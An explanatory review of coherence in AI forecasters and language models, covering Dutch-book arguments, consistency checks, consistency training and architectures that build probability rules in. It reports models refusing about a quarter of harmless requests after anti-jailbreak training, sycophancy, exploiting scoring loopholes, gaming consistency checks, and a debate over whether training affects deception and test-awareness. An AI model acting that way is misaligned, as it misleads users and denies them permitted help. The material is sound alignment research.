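Suppose an agent gives every event a probability of 0.5 and believes that, for any two events, there is a 2/3 chance that exactly one happens. These beliefs are coherent for any four events, because they are correct if exactly two of the four happen and every choice of two is equally likely. But among five events, at most six of the ten pairs can have exactly one event happen. If the agent pays 2/3 of a dollar per pair for tickets that each pay $1 when exactly one of the two events happens, the ten tickets cost $6.67 and pay at most $6. With 100 events, the 4,950 tickets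 cost $3,300 and pay at most $2,500. An agent could end up with such beliefs just by overestimating how often unrelated events turn out differently.

Checking larger groups of events limits the sure loss. If every pair has probability m/(2m − 1) of differing, then every group of up to 2m events is coherent and every larger group is incoherent. The sure loss on these tickets is always less than 1/(2m) of what the agent pays. An agent that passes for every group of four can therefore lose almost 25%, while one that passes for every group of 100 loses less than 1%. This holds only for beliefs this uniform, but it suggests that an agent may lose little from incoherence once the checks cover large groups.

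### A forecaster patched to pass some checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues made an early measurement of how coherent language models are when forecasting real events. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related ones, and asked the models each question separately. For example, a model might give the probability that the United States passes a certain law, that Canada does, and that both do. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, are now more than two years old.

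They wanted a measure that treats small and large conflicts differently. If an agent trades any amount at fixed prices, even a tiny inconsistency gives a bookmaker unlimited profit. Their arbitrage metric instead uses a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a statement with probability a whose negation has probability b, it is

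−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a statement and its negation both have a probability of 0.51, as in the first section, the metric is 0.0004. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. The metric is higher for the same error near 0 or 1, so 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although their sum is also 0.1 away from 1. The three 90-cent tickets above would score about 0.60, sixty times the threshold.

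By this standard the models were quite incoherent. On the news questions, o1-mini exceeded the threshold in 18% to 66% of cases, depending on the check. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, partly because better models do better at both. The correlation was strongest for the check on conditional probabilities (0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions). For negation it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate.

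Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more consistent without retraining it. Their patch takes a question, generates the related questions for one of the checks, and asks the model all of them. It then returns the probability to which the trader would move the price of the original question. The table gives the average arbitrage metric for GPT-4o mini on news questions, first without a patch and then after four rounds of patching on a single check. (The Brier score in the last row is the average squared error of the forecasts, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.)

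| Check | What it requires | No patch | Negation patch | Expected-evidence patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | Equal probabilities for A and a rewording of A | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
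| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | P(A) P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
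| Brier score | | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

The negation patch nearly eliminated conflicts between statements and their negations, but results on five of the other checks got worse, some of them much worse, and the forecasts became less accurate. The patch adjusts each answer using only the answer to its negation, so nothing keeps the answers to "A" and "A and B" consistent with each other.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that patching on one check doesn't reliably improve the others or the accuracy of the forecasts. That is fair, but patching on expected evidence (the last column) gave more encouraging results. It lowered the average on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because each round adds a new related question, so the final answer draws on more information. However, the share of negation cases above the threshold rose from 43% to 53%. These results all come from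 one small model.

A patch doesn't even guarantee consistency on its own check. Suppose a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The patch roughly averages each answer with that of its own paraphrase, so the first becomes about 0.55 and the second about 0.65. Both have moved, but they are still 0.1 apart, because each was adjusted toward a different partner. (Training a model directly to ignore wording is a different approach, and the next section covers it.)

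Repeating the patch narrows the gap if the answers along the chain of paraphrases converge. But patching on all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further level of repetition multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost per question at about 2 cents for one level and $2,500 for four. They suggest training a model on the patched answers instead, which would be amortized computation in the sense of the first section.

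### Would many checks produce a single model of the world?

A forecaster can pass one local check trivially, but Paleka and colleagues expect it to struggle to pass many varied checks unless it has a consistent model of the world. If they are right, training on enough small checks would lead to global coherence, because a single underlying model is the easiest way to pass them all.

The choice of checks matters. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks, which require it to add or multiply probabilities correctly. The two conditional checks were also among the best predictors of accuracy, so it seems plausible that some checks test a forecaster's model of the world much more rigorously than others.

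The consistent model that is easiest to learn may not be a good one. A forecaster that recognizes when one statement implies or rewords another, but treats all other events as independent, can pass all ten checks by multiplying probabilities. Yet its forecasts will not reflect that a recession makes a government more likely to lose an election. The self-consistency loss for Bayes' rule had a similar loophole when the likelihood was learned. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better, and they suggest training against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail.

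Their experiments don't settle whether the reply is right, because the patches used at most two checks at a time and left the model's weights unchanged. The results above show that passing checks of any fixed size doesn't guarantee coherence, but training might still tend to find one underlying model. A direct test would train a model on checks that involve up to four events and then look for sure losses among five or more. Answering from a single distribution would prevent such losses, but a model that had learned only to pass the checks could have large ones.

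## Training language models to answer consistently

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that it gives matching answers to inputs that call for the same answer, whereas a patch corrects answers one question at a time and leaves the weights unchanged. Consistency training is a small-scale case of the amortization claim. For example, if a user's opinion shouldn't affect an answer, direct computation would mean deleting the opinion from every prompt and answering what is left. Consistency training teaches the model to answer the original prompt as if the opinion weren't there.

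### Three choices and one example

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give these methods a common form. Training minimizes the average of

d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where x is a question and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it. Developers have to choose which presentations the model should treat alike (τ), what has to match (f), and how to measure a mismatch (d). The thing that has to match can be the model's words or its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally before it produces any words.

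*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question. In the clean prompt, the user asks what 2 + 2 is and offers (A) 5 and (B) 4. The wrapped prompt is the same, except that the user first mentions liking answer A. A model that switches to A is sycophantic, meaning it goes along with the user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong.

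The output-based method, bias-augmented consistency training, works as follows:

1. The model answers the clean prompt. Suppose it says B.
2. Training shows it the wrapped prompt and raises the probability of that same answer.
3. The mismatch is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the user's opinion had lowered the probability of B to 0.3, the loss is 1.2. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.1.

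The model's own answer to the clean prompt serves as the target, so nobody has to supply the fact that 2 + 2 is 4. But if the model had answered A to that prompt, the same procedure would have trained it to say A more reliably.

The activation-based method, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, records the model's activations for the clean prompt and trains the model to reproduce them for the wrapped one, without using the answer. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations. Comparing activations at every position in the prompt made training unstable, so the method compares them only over the ending that the two prompts share, which here is the question and its options.

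Both methods keep the target from the clean prompt fixed, as temporal-difference learning does with its own target. If training could also adjust the target, the model might reduce the mismatch by giving a worse answer to the clean prompt.

### Opinions and refusals

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current models. They inserted a user's suggestion of a wrong answer into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The table shows the percentage of the time each model avoided the suggested answer.

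| Model | No training | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

The Gemma models gained about 10 to 15 percentage points, while Gemini had less room to improve and gained at most 3. Accuracy on the unmodified questions hardly changed, although the activation-based method lowered it by about 2.5 points for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemini.

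Using the model's own answers as targets mattered. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini became more sycophantic and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

In another experiment, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time when the clean activations were copied directly into it as it processed the wrapped prompt. Training the model to produce those activations itself achieved only about 40% of the improvement from copying. This looks like an amortization gap, although the comparison isn't exact, because the copying covered the whole prompt and the training covered only its ending.

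The same methods apply to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it. The clean prompt is the plain request, and the target is the refusal that the model gives to it. Irpan and colleagues kept only training cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they measured the percentage of requests answered on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones:

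| Training | Harmful (ClearHarm) | Harmful (WildguardTest) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Outputs | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

The output-based method stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. These requests were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, and the two harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 requests. Still, the result shows a drawback of learning from examples which inputs to treat alike, because the model learned to treat some harmless requests like the harmful ones they resemble.

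Output-based training can make a model's words match without making its activations match. In Gemma 3 4B, it made the activations for the two prompts less alike. On Gemini, combining output-based and activation-based training worked about as well as output-based training alone.

### Training on the model's current answers

The output-based method writes its targets once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorize the wording of the examples. In their version, the model answers the wrapped prompt at every training step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, scores the answer token by token. The mismatch for each token is

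log(probability from the model being trained) − log(probability from the frozen copy).

Suppose the user's opinion leads the model to answer A with probability 0.6, but the frozen copy, whose prompt omits the opinion, gives A a probability of 0.02. The mismatch is log(0.6/0.02) = log 30, or about 3.4, so training makes A less likely. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model currently makes.

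Before this training, three open models gave the wrong answer that the user had suggested an average of 15.4% of the time. The offline method reduced this to 11.2% and the on-policy method to 8.1%. The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. After offline training against sycophancy, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 15 to 35 points lower on three general tests, while on-policy training kept it within about 7 points of its original scores. Han and colleagues also report that on-policy training gave better resistance to attackers that adapt to the defended model, but their figures for the offline method contradict one another.

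Generating and scoring new answers at every step increases the computation needed for training. In the first section's notation, T rises and f stays the same.

The same procedure can teach a model to use knowledge that it has but doesn't apply. The frozen copy is given a relevant safety fact, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for toddlers, while the model being trained gets only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. Training builds the effect of this reminder into the weights, so that it doesn't have to be included in each prompt. Han and colleagues tested the models on safety topics left out of training. The on-policy method did better than the offline one on two of three models and equally well on the other.

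### What carries over

Premise 3, that what holds for the training cases also holds for later ones, requires more than success on the kind of prompt used in training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and tested it on four:

- *Opinions.* How far a user's suggestion shifts the model's answers, with the untrained model set to 1.
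- *Jailbreaks.* The share of disguised harmful requests that the model answers.
- *Frustration.* How frustrated the model's responses sound, on a scale from 0 to 10, when a user keeps rejecting them.
- *Forced openings.* How much more often the model complies with a harmful request when an attacker has written the beginning of its response.

Lower is better in every column.

| Trained against | Opinions | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Forced openings |
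|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Opinions (activations) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (outputs) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (outputs) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Seven of the nine results for failures that training didn't target improved, two of them barely. Training against jailbreaks more than halved the effect of users' opinions. But training against frustration raised the share of harmful requests answered from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. They think training against one failure also reduces another when both need the same correction, but makes it worse when they need opposite ones.

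Gautam and colleagues propose that the model learned a more stable refusal, which also helped with other kinds of pressure. The jailbreak row is hard to explain this way, because the model answered slightly more of the disguised requests after training (51%) than before (49%). Irpan and colleagues had reduced this share from 76% to 11% for Gemma 3 27B with the same basic method and requests from the same dataset, so the details of the training data or procedure must matter a great deal. The table covers only one model and doesn't compare all the methods on each failure.

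Training transferred more reliably within one kind of failure. A prompt full of biographical facts about someone can lead a model to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained a model to ignore such facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 real and fictional figures, 43 of whom were not used in this training. With the output-based method, the model no longer took on any of these identities.

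Consistency also carries over from one set of factual questions to another. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents and answer from them. Rewording a question can change both the documents and the answer. The training method rewards the model when its answer to one wording resembles its answers to the others. Because all of these answers can change during training, the model could earn the reward by giving the same empty answer every time. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages this.

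One test used two sets of questions that need long answers, ELI5 and Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model rated consistent across wordings, with the percentage it rated accurate in brackets.

| Tested on | No training | Trained on the same set | Trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 62.8 (74) | 72.7 (78) | 69.5 (74) |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 (61) | 59.3 (59) | 56.8 (57) |

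Training on the other set gave about 60–70% of the improvement in consistency. Accuracy stayed the same on ELI5 and fell by 4 points on Natural Questions. The paper concedes that a model can become consistently wrong but says this is better than being wrong in a different way each time, which is debatable. The paper also observes that made-up answers vary more between wordings than correct ones, so a user can treat disagreement as a warning of an error, and training that makes the wrong answers agree would remove that warning.

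Evidence from reasoning problems is weaker. *CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on groups of six questions with the same structure but different facts, such as whether two films are both documentaries about a certain country. For each group, the model wrote one short program that had to answer all six questions. One version of the training rewarded every correct answer, while another rewarded correct answers only if the program got at least four of the six right.

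Ye and colleagues then counted how often a program answered at least five of six new questions correctly. Averaged over five datasets, the untrained model did so for 18.2% of groups, the model with a reward per answer for 23.0%, and the model with the group requirement for 23.5%. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. Training on groups may have helped, but requiring success on most of a group added little. The test questions came from the same five datasets as the training questions, so the experiment does little to test transfer to other tasks.

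### A general aim, or a way to entrench faults?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose consistency across inputs as a general aim for training. Standard training scores each answer separately, but many faults are visible only when we compare answers. Praise for a user's essay may look fine until the same model criticizes the essay to a user who dislikes it. They would therefore extend the usual training objective with a score for consistency across groups of inputs. They also hope that a model trained on some consistency rules will respect others, much as models trained to follow certain instructions learn to follow new ones.

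Africa and Mani reply, in effect, that consistency is worthwhile only if the model is consistent about the right thing. They gave each of 108 open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the results for the activation-based and output-based methods, with 20 runs for each combination. "Improved" is the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, and "change" is the average change in its frequency, in percentage points.

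| Fault | Activations: improved | Activations: change | Outputs: improved | Outputs: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| General bad behavior after training on narrow bad examples | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

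Africa and Mani think that consistency training suppresses unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. In their view, exploiting a scoring system is unstable because a model can do it in many ways, while sycophancy is stable because sycophantic answers mostly follow the same template of validation and praise. As support, they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much when the models exploited the scoring system as when they were sycophantic. This evidence is indirect because they measured differences between two models, not how stable one model's behavior is when the prompt changes.

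Africa and Mani's other five methods enforce agreement across, for example, repeated samples or answer formats. Every version includes the user's opinion, so a model can satisfy these methods by always agreeing with the user. The increase in sycophancy under the two methods that remove the opinion from the clean prompt is more surprising, because Irpan and colleagues had found the opposite. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with models that mostly answered clean prompts well, whereas their own models were already sycophantic and often answered even clean prompts badly.

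This explanation is plausible but perhaps incomplete. The example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and gives the model no opinion to agree with. A model trained only on examples where it confirms the user's answer might still reply with a confirmation, but whether the explanation holds depends on how often that happened.

The effect of consistency training depends on the model's earlier training. Across the Llama models that Africa and Mani compared, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. In the versions trained further to follow instructions and human preferences, the average change was −0.2 points. The risk is therefore greatest when developers apply consistency training early, before they have dealt with faults such as sycophancy.

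Pres and colleagues accept that consistency shouldn't be the only objective, and suggest combining it with rewards for helpful answers. But rewards can also favor sycophantic answers. When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to select the training answers, sycophancy still increased.

The two papers also differ about deception. Pres and colleagues argue that a deceptive model would find it harder to keep up its strategy if it had to be consistent across a wide enough range of situations and in explaining its own behavior. They admit that the same pressure might lead a model to represent itself as a single agent, and so to recognize when someone is testing it. Africa and Mani expect deception to be one of the stable faults that consistency training tends to reinforce. Neither paper tests these predictions. On the narrower question of whether consistency training corrects stable errors,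 the experiments support Africa and Mani, because a penalty for disagreement contains no information about which answer is right.

### What invariance leaves out

Invariance to irrelevant wording is part of coherence. An agent that assigns different probabilities to a statement and its paraphrase is open to a Dutch book. If a model answers 100 questions, each worded ten ways, perfect invariance reduces its 1,000 answers to 100, one per question. Coherence also requires those 100 answers to be consistent with one another.

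Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, however the questions are worded. These probabilities are incoherent because they sum to more than 1. The methods of Irpan and colleagues would not correct this, because the two questions call for different answers. Nor would they correct errors in how beliefs change with new evidence, or incoherent preferences among three or more options, which a later section examines.

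Pres and colleagues include some of these relations through equivariance, the requirement that a change to the input produce a corresponding change in the output. Negating a statement, for example, should change its probability from p to 1 − p. Another of their rules requires the model to give opposite verdicts on two statements that contradict each other. This works if one of the statements is true, but applied to every contradictory pair, it would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia". Even with correct rules, passing a chosen set of checks wouldn't ensure overall coherence, as the previous section showed.

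A model's stated probabilities also have to match its behavior. Pres and colleagues describe training a model to predict how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then comparing the prediction with how often it answers correctly across many samples. This method requires an answer key, unlike training on wording alone.

Invariance to wording can make other kinds of incoherence easier to exploit. Suppose a model's preferences form a cycle under some wordings but not others. A trader who wants to use the model as a money pump has to find a wording that produces the cycle. If consistency training extends the cycle to every wording, the trader no longer has to search for one.

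## Coherence built into the architecture

Some networks are designed so that no setting of their parameters can produce conflicting answers, whereas consistency training only makes conflicts less likely. Suppose a network outputs one number p for the probability of rain, and a fixed formula gives 1 − p for the probability of no rain. The two add up to 1 for every input, even before training. For this one rule, premise 3 (that what holds for the training choices also holds for later ones) needs no further evidence. It is still unclear how much of coherence such designs can cover and what they prevent a network from representing.

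### One score per option

Suppose a policy gives each option x a score s(x) that doesn't depend on the other options, and picks the option with the higher score. Its choices can't form a cycle, because they follow a ranking by a single number. With 1,000 options, 1,000 scores determine the choice in all 499,500 pairs, including those that no training example covered. If a language model instead reads both options in one prompt and names the better one, its choices can still form cycles, because its assessment of A may depend on whether A appears next to B or C.

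The Bradley–Terry model, which developers often use to learn scores from human comparisons, turns scores into probabilities:

P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, both odds are 1.5. The odds of A over C must then be 2.25, a probability of about 69%.

Now suppose the data show that C beats A 60% of the time. The best fit gives all three options the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair and misses the pattern. Its average loss is 0.693 nats per comparison, only slightly worse than the 0.673 of a model that reproduces the data exactly, so a developer who watched only the loss might not notice.

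The pattern may be real even if every judge is coherent. It arises if 80% of judges are split evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the other 20% evenly among the three reverse rankings. Each judge's preferences are transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A single score per option can't describe these judges, and a later section presents evidence that one ranking also fits some language models poorly.

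### When a win rate stands in for a probability

Bradley–Terry training can also make accurate probabilities worse. Suppose a robot pushes a cube toward a target. Half the time the cube stops short, half the time it overshoots, and it never stops on the target. After each push, a judge compares two of these three outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. "On target" beats "short" whenever the cube overshoots, and beats "overshot" whenever the cube stops short, so it wins half of its comparisons, as do the other two outcomes. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives each outcome a probability of one third, including the one that never happens, and more comparisons won't correct this.

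Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found this effect in a simulated version of the task with 12 possible outcomes. They calculated the true probabilities by running each push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction. A small language model trained on these probabilities put only 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred. After Bradley–Terry training with 64 comparisons per situation, this share rose to 39% in one run and 43% in another, close to the 38% they had calculated in advance for the objective's optimum.

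The comparisons contained enough information. Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which takes the judge's rule into account, left at most 0.6% probability on outcomes that never occurred. In the cube example, "short" beats "on target" only when the cube stops short, so a win rate of 50% means a probability of 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% for "overshot", which leaves nothing for "on target".

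With a safety threshold chosen before the Bradley–Terry training, the model wrongly rejected the push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, but doing so requires the true frequencies that the comparisons were meant to replace. When Shi and colleagues removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list, a shift of about 29 percentage points remained, but its average effect on decisions was small. The experiment covers one small model, one task and one judge. After training, the model's 12 probabilities were less accurate but still coherent, because they added up to 1.

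A policy's score for an option also depends on how the option is described, and there can be several ways to describe it. Suppose a policy scores a train higher when told it "arrives on time 19 days in 20" than when told it "arrives late one day in 20". A trader can charge the policy a small fee to swap a ticket with the second description for one with the first, then describe the new ticket as late one day in 20 and offer the swap again. This works as long as the policy scores its own ticket by the trader's latest description. In earlier, less controlled tests by Shi and colleagues, reordering a description changed a model's estimate of danger by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 15.6 in the worst of eight cases.

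### Distances that respect detours

Suppose a navigation program estimates the shortest time from A to B at 5 minutes, from B to C at 4, and from A to C at 12. These estimates conflict, because going through B takes 9 minutes. The triangle inequality requires that the distance from A to C never exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If an agent is penalized 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, the best possible values satisfy this inequality, as *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The distances may differ by direction, since a road can be slower uphill than down.

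Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, built networks that can't break the rule. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network N measures the difference between two lists:

d(x, y) = N(φ(y) − φ(x)).

The difference from x to z equals the difference from x to y plus the difference from y to z. The inequality therefore holds if N(a + b) ≤ N(a) + N(b) for all a and b. Two restrictions on N ensure this:

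1. N is convex, so its value halfway between a and b is at most the average of N(a) and N(b).
2. Doubling the input to N doubles its output. N(a + b) is therefore twice the value halfway between a and b, which is at most N(a) + N(b).

The encoder can be any network. Ordinary straight-line distance also satisfies both restrictions, but it is the same in both directions and can't represent some simple maps. For example, walking between opposite corners of a square block means walking along two sides. To match these walking distances with straight lines, two opposite corners would each have to lie halfway between the other two, so they would be the same point even though they are two sides apart.

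*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (Wang and Isola, 2022) uses intervals instead. In the simplest case, each state has one number. The distance from a state at 2 to a state at 5 is 3, the length of the interval between them, and the distance back is 0. A detour has to cover at least the same interval, so it can't be shorter. The full design gives each state many such numbers and measures the combined length of overlapping intervals.

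These designs can turn local checks into a global limit, which the pairwise checks discussed earlier couldn't do. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) describes a training method that makes estimated distances as large as possible while capping the distance across each observed step at that step's actual cost. If a path has ten steps that cost 1 each, the estimated distance from start to finish can't exceed 10, even if no training example contains that pair.

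The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. *NFTR* (2026) points out that the inequality holds before any training, and that a network that returned zero for every pair would satisfy it. Pitis and colleagues trained networks to predict shortest routes in six large graphs. Their best design had a lower error than an unconstrained network on four graphs and a higher error on the other two, nearly double on one of them (10.6 against 5.8). Shortest routes obey the inequality on every graph, so even a correct rule can make a network less accurate. The rule helped more consistently in small grid worlds where training covered only some of the goals.

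Sometimes the rule is wrong for the quantity being learned. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) explains that ordinary value learning passes through the values of imperfect policies, which needn't obey the inequality. An agent that gets lost on the way from A to C may take longer than it would via B. Pitis and colleagues also warn against applying the rule to judgments of similarity. A dog may look a lot like both a cat and a wolf, even though cats don't look much like wolves.

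### One distribution for many questions

A probabilistic circuit computes probabilities by adding and multiplying. Suppose 40% of days are stormy and 60% are calm. On stormy days the probability of rain is 0.8 and of a late train 0.7, while on calm days they are 0.1 and 0.2. Rain and delays are independent within each type of day. The circuit multiplies within each type and adds across the two:

P(rain and late) = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.236.

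To find the probability of rain alone, we replace the numbers for delays with 1 and run the circuit again, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) describes this procedure for circuits in general. Dividing 0.236 by 0.38 gives a 62% probability of a late train if it rains. These answers come from one distribution, so they would pass every check that Paleka and colleagues applied to forecasters. But someone first has to translate each question into the circuit's variables, and they might translate two wordings of the same question differently.

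Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, note that summing over unobserved variables is intractable in general, but that a circuit of additions and multiplications with the right structure allows it in time proportional to the circuit's size. Each multiplication must combine parts with no variables in common, and each addition must combine parts with the same variables. But some distributions that other models describe compactly need enormous circuits, unless problems that most computer scientists consider hard are easy.

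Other questions, such as finding the most probable combination of values for some variables while summing over the rest, need further restrictions. A circuit can be structured to answer this question quickly for one chosen set of variables, but the 2021 paper explains that structuring it to do so for every set a user might ask about is infeasible.

### Rules in the output layer

A constraint layer is a final step that converts a network's raw outputs into answers that obey a stated rule. For example, to ensure that P(A and B) doesn't exceed P(A), a network can output P(A) and a fraction g between 0 and 1, and the layer can compute P(A and B) as g × P(A). But this doesn't ensure that P(A and B) stays below or equal to P(B). If P(A) is 0.8, P(B) is 0.3 and g is 0.9, the layer gives 0.72 for P(A and B). Assigning probabilities to the four combinations of A and B and making them add up to 1 satisfies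 every rule for two events. For n events this takes 2ⁿ outputs, the same growth that made coherence require so much computation in the first place.

A layer can be very useful even if it enforces only some of the constraints. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. Their networks propose a movement for each face of an object, and a final step averages these into one shift and one rotation for the whole object. This step prevents predicted objects from bending or stretching, but it does not stop them from passing through each other. In preliminary experiments, adding the step improved the predictions substantially.

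### Strings and claims

A left-to-right language model gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) shows by counting that these probabilities can't conflict, even in an untrained model. For example, if a text has two words, each "yes" or "no", there are four possible texts. Their probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers determine the distribution. The model supplies exactly three: one for the first word, and one for the second word after each possible first word.

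This guarantee covers strings, but coherent beliefs are about claims. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" are different strings, so a model's probabilities of answering "yes" to each needn't add up to 1, even though coherent beliefs about the bill would. Although GPT-4o mini generates text from left to right, Paleka and colleagues found many conflicts of this kind in its forecasts.

Masked language models predict hidden words from the text on both sides, and their probabilities can conflict even as predictions of text. For the two-word texts, such a model gives four probabilities, which are the chances of "yes" in each position given each possible word in the other. Suppose the first word has a 0.9 probability of being "yes" whatever the second word is, while the second has a 0.9 probability of being "yes" if the first is "yes" but only 0.1 if the first is "no". The first two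 probabilities imply that the words are independent and the other two imply that they are strongly related, so no distribution over the four texts fits them all.

Young and colleagues found many such conflicts in masked models that are now several years old. On a test of academic knowledge, UL2-20B gave different answers 14% of the time when the same question was masked in two ways. For RoBERTa-large, a probability they calculated from seven related ones typically differed from the model's own figure by a factor of about 2.2. Taking the most confident of several conflicting answers often improved accuracy, so the conflicting answers contain useful information. Building one joint distribution from them is harder. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) shows that one common construction can change a model's probabilities even when they were already compatible.

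### Built-in and learned symmetry

The best measurements of what a built-in rule adds come from physics, from models called interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Rotating the whole group should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. Developers can build this form of equivariance into the network, or they can train an unconstrained network on rotated copies of its examples, much as consistency training uses rewrapped prompts.

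In their experiments with solid objects, Brehmer and colleagues found that training on transformed copies made an ordinary network as data-efficient as an equivariant one, given thousands of passes through the data. With unlimited data and equal computation, the equivariant network still had about half the error. This advantage stayed roughly constant as computation grew a thousandfold. But they measured computation in theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten.

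Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with computation for interatomic potentials. Increasing computation tenfold reduced the error of an unconstrained network by 28%, and that of the network with the most detailed built-in symmetry by 60%. Penalizing the unconstrained network for violating symmetry didn't make its error fall faster as computation increased, although each training step took about six times as much computation.

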